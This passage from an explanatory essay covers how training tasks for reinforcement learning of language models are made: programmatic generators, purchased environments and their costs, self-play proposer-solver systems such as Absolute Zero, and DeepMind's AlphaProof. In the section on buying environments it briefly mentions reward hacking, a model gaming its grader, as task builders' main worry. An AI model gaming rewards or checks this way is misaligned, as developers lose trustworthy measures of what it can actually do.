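and N is the model's size. For the base models, one of their fits gives K_max = 0.163 and N₀ = 17 billion parameters. Ten times as many problems then cut the failures of a 7-billion-parameter model by about 10 per cent and those of a 72-billion-parameter model by about 26 per cent. Larger models get more out of each problem, but under this formula even an enormous one would gain no more than 31 per cent.

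These gains were mostly limited to mathematics. Coding and science scores barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Having plenty of mathematics problems therefore doesn't make up for a shortage of tasks in other fields.

The mix of problems matters as well as their number. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100, 200 or 500 generated problems. The problems were either all easy or an even mix of easy, medium and hard. The table shows the model's accuracy on new problems of mixed difficulty.

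| Training set | Counting | Graphs | Spatial puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 29.4% | 26.1% |
| 100 easy | 21.9% | 33.3% | 49.9% |
| 100 mixed | 44.2% | 29.1% | 56.6% |
| 500 easy | 44.2% | 36.5% | 53.1% |
| 500 mixed | 35.5% | 34.0% | 55.7% |

In counting, training on 100 mixed problems helped as much as training on 500 easy ones. In graph reasoning, the easy sets did better, because the model often ran out of tokens on large graphs before answering. Bauer and colleagues ran each setup once and used 200 to 500 test questions, so differences of a few points may be noise. They also used the same number of training steps for every set in a given subject, so the model made fewer passes through the larger sets. That may explain why 500 mixed counting problems did worse than 100.

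Developers can also collect more worked solutions to the problems they already have. In CoScale-RL, Chen and colleagues gave one copy of a very small model about 30,000 solutions to 4,700 problems, and another copy one solution to each of 32,000 problems. After RL, the first copy solved 14.2 per cent of held-out problems and the second 5.6 per cent. The first also made more attempts per problem during RL, so the extra solutions per problem account for only part of the difference.

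### Problems that a program can generate

The most direct way to recreate Go's endless supply of problems is to write a program that makes them. Each environment in RLVE generates random problems at a chosen level of difficulty and checks the model's answers. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer list. Training starts at level 0. Once the model gets at least 90 per cent of its attempts right at the highest level in use, the program adds the next level, and it drops the lowest levels as the range moves up. The problems get harder as the model improves, much as the opponent did in self-play.

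A program can generate problems without being able to solve them. It can make a Sudoku puzzle by filling in a valid grid and blanking out some cells, and the checker only has to apply the rules to verify an answer. It can make an integration problem by differentiating a function and giving the model the derivative to integrate. Such programs could, in principle, supply training problems that no person can solve.

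Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand. They trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of them and tested each model on 50 others. Every increase in the number of training environments improved performance on the unfamiliar ones. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the shortage was of different kinds of task.

Adjusting the difficulty also helped. With the same 256 environments, models did consistently worse when each environment drew its problems from a fixed range of levels. Zeng and colleagues say that earlier collections of generators, including Reasoning Gym, used fixed ranges. The 3.37-point gain on the ProRL model, which had levelled off, combines the effects of new kinds of task and adjustable difficulty, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

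Writing a generator takes much more work than running one. Zeng and colleagues had leading language models write the environments, but found it hard to keep the instructions clear, the problems valid and the checkers reliable without human help. Newer models may do better. Some kinds of difficulty are also easier to add than others. For example, a generator can easily produce longer lists, which take more care to sort but probably no new ideas.

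### Buying environments

Most office work has no task generator, so developers buy or build environments one at a time. An environment might include a copy of a spreadsheet program, tasks such as summarising revenue by region, and a script that compares each result with a reference solution. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling environments.

For a 2026 post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain spoke with 18 people at such companies and at AI developers. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost $300,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By comparison,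 Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026.

These prices may rise. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that developers will move from generated problems and low-paid contractors to experts who spend months building tasks. Mechanize sells environments, so it would benefit from that shift. Its argument relies on an estimate, which Barber and Denain also quote, that RL training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. At that rate, a flawed $200 task wastes far more money in compute than the developer saved by buying it cheaply.

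By the same rough estimate, a developer spending $5 billion on RL compute would need about 2 million tasks. At $200 each, the tasks would add 8 per cent to the compute bill, and at $2,000 each they would add 83 per cent. At $20,000 each, they would cost eight times as much as the compute, though the ratio would be lower if longer tasks also used more compute per attempt, which seems likely. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle at present prices, but it could become so if only expert-made tasks are hard enough to teach the model anything.

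The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried more about quality. Their top requirement was protection against reward hacking, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to check for it. Several named quality control as the main bottleneck, because companies must manage many contractors and make sure they don't hand the work to a language model. The same difficulty led Anthropic to freeze changes to its environments for a month in spring 2026.

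A task is also useful for only a limited time. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 to 3 per cent of the time at the start, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reached about 70 per cent. As the model improves, some purchased tasks therefore become too easy to be useful, but some that were too hard become usable.

### Problems from existing text and from real use

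Pre-training text is another possible source of tasks. Chen and colleagues note that Cen and colleagues turned it into question-and-answer pairs for RL in 2025. The text is plentiful and covers nearly every field, so it could supply tasks in fields that mathematics and coding problems don't cover. But a program can check an answer only if the answer is short and clearly stated in the text, so the approach suits facts and calculations better than long pieces of work. The model may also simply remember the answer from pre-training.

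Developers can also train models on the work people already give them. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can use its users' data to build training tasks. These tasks are very realistic, and Silver and Sutton's proposal to learn from long streams of experience depends on this kind of data. However, a customer makes each request only once, while group-based RL compares many attempts from the same starting point. The developer has to rebuild the situation in a simulator or learn from single attempts, whose results may depend as much on the customer as on the model.

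### Models that write their own problems

If a language model could set its own problems, RL would come much closer to self-play in Go. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to propose coding problems and to solve them:

1. As proposer, the model looks at some of its earlier problems and writes a different one, usually a short program with an input.
2. Python runs the program to find the correct output. The system discards programs that fail.
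3. As solver, the same model sees two of the three parts (program, input and output) and has to work out the third.
4. Python checks the answer, and training updates the model in both roles.

The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is 1 − s if the results are mixed, and 0 if all attempts succeed or all fail. For a problem with a true pass rate of p and n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is therefore

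(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n.

With eight attempts per problem, the proposer's reward is highest when the solver's pass rate is about 26 per cent. As the solver improves, old problems become too easy to earn much reward, so the proposer has to keep finding harder ones.

Zhao and colleagues used no outside problems for RL, yet their system scored 1.8 points higher on average than earlier models that had trained on human-selected problems. Versions of a coding model with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. RL on code alone also raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The models had already been trained on human text, though, and the larger gains of the larger models could mean that RL was drawing on that knowledge.

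Total gains of this kind don't show how much a model would improve with further training. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* fits a saturating curve to its theorem-proving results, which suggests that self-play can level off even when it never runs out of new problems.

The proposer's reward may be part of the reason, because it measures only difficulty. A program full of arbitrary arithmetic can be hard to trace but teach the solver nothing useful for other tasks. The training problems are also limited to those the proposer can generate. Because it shares a network with the solver, both are likely to miss the same things, as happened with rings of stones in KataGo's self-play.

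Outside coding, the system also needs a source of correct answers. If the model writes its own answer key, training will reward its mistakes. Zeng and colleagues built their environments by hand partly to avoid this.

Several projects have tried to extend the method beyond code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver on questions that take several search steps to answer, with an external search system as the source of facts. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, so it writes questions that need more steps. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver. Using a model as the judge brings back the problem of imperfect graders.

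### AlphaProof, the closest copy of the Go method

Google DeepMind avoided the need for a fallible judge by working on mathematical proofs, where a program can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to proofs written in the formal language Lean. Each move is a command that changes what remains to be proved. A network generates possible commands and estimates how many steps remain, a tree search explores sequences of commands, and Lean verifies the finished proof.

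The method still needed problems to start from. Far fewer had been written in Lean than in ordinary language, so DeepMind trained a language model to translate from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal ones, partly by translating each problem many times. A wrong translation could still be useful even if the resulting statement was false, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them.

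A scheduler then favoured problems near AlphaProof's level, much as a good opponent in Go provides a well-matched game. It prioritised problems that were new or had mixed results over those that AlphaProof always or never solved, and it allowed more search after each failure. During training, AlphaProof proved or disproved a growing share of the collection until only a fraction remained undecided, so even this huge set was running out.

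DeepMind spent about 100,000 TPU-days translating the problems into training tasks and about 80,000 on the main RL run. When a machine can make and check tasks, developers can use compute to produce more of them.

AlphaProof generated its own training tasks for the hardest problems. For each problem, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of related versions, such as simpler or more general ones, and a copy of AlphaProof trained on them until it could prove the original. The table shows the share of problems solved with different amounts of compute per problem.

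| Average compute per problem | Method | Past olympiad problems | University contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the olympiad problems, each tenfold increase in compute added about 4 to 5 percentage points over the whole range. Growth was therefore close to log-linear, and the last 4.4 points required another 450 TPU-days per problem.

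DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Experts translated the problems by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the five that did not involve geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. For each problem it solved, it trained on variants of that problem for two to three days, far longer than contestants have. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which earns a silver medal and is one point short of gold.

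Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On a set of past olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 72.6 per cent of the algebra problems but only 20.3 per cent of the combinatorics problems. In a small test, the translation model correctly translated 81 per cent of algebra problems but only 33 per cent of combinatorics problems. Poor training tasks may therefore have held AlphaProof back in combinatorics, although the subject may also be harder to handle in Lean.

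### What formal mathematics shares with Go

Lean gives AlphaProof most of what made Go suitable for RL. The rules are exact, the program can return to any earlier position and try something else, and a verified proof is correct even if it looks strange. Proving or disproving a statement also resembles a game that one side has to win, because the program can still succeed on a false statement by disproving it.

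The main difference is that mathematics has no single starting position, so the variety of AlphaProof's training depended on the million problems people had already written. Those problems also use a fixed library of known concepts. Hubert and colleagues point out that research mathematics requires new concepts as well as proofs. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving, and they add that nobody yet knows how to give a machine a sense of which concepts are interesting.

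Most other work also lacks an exact way to check answers. Software comes closest, because a program can run the code, but tests rarely cover everything a user wants. No tool like Lean can check a business plan, a legal argument or a proposed experiment, and translating one into formal terms would leave out much of what makes it good or bad. In these fields, developers can't make more tasks simply by using more compute. The supply grows only as fast as people can write and check tasks, or as real results come in.
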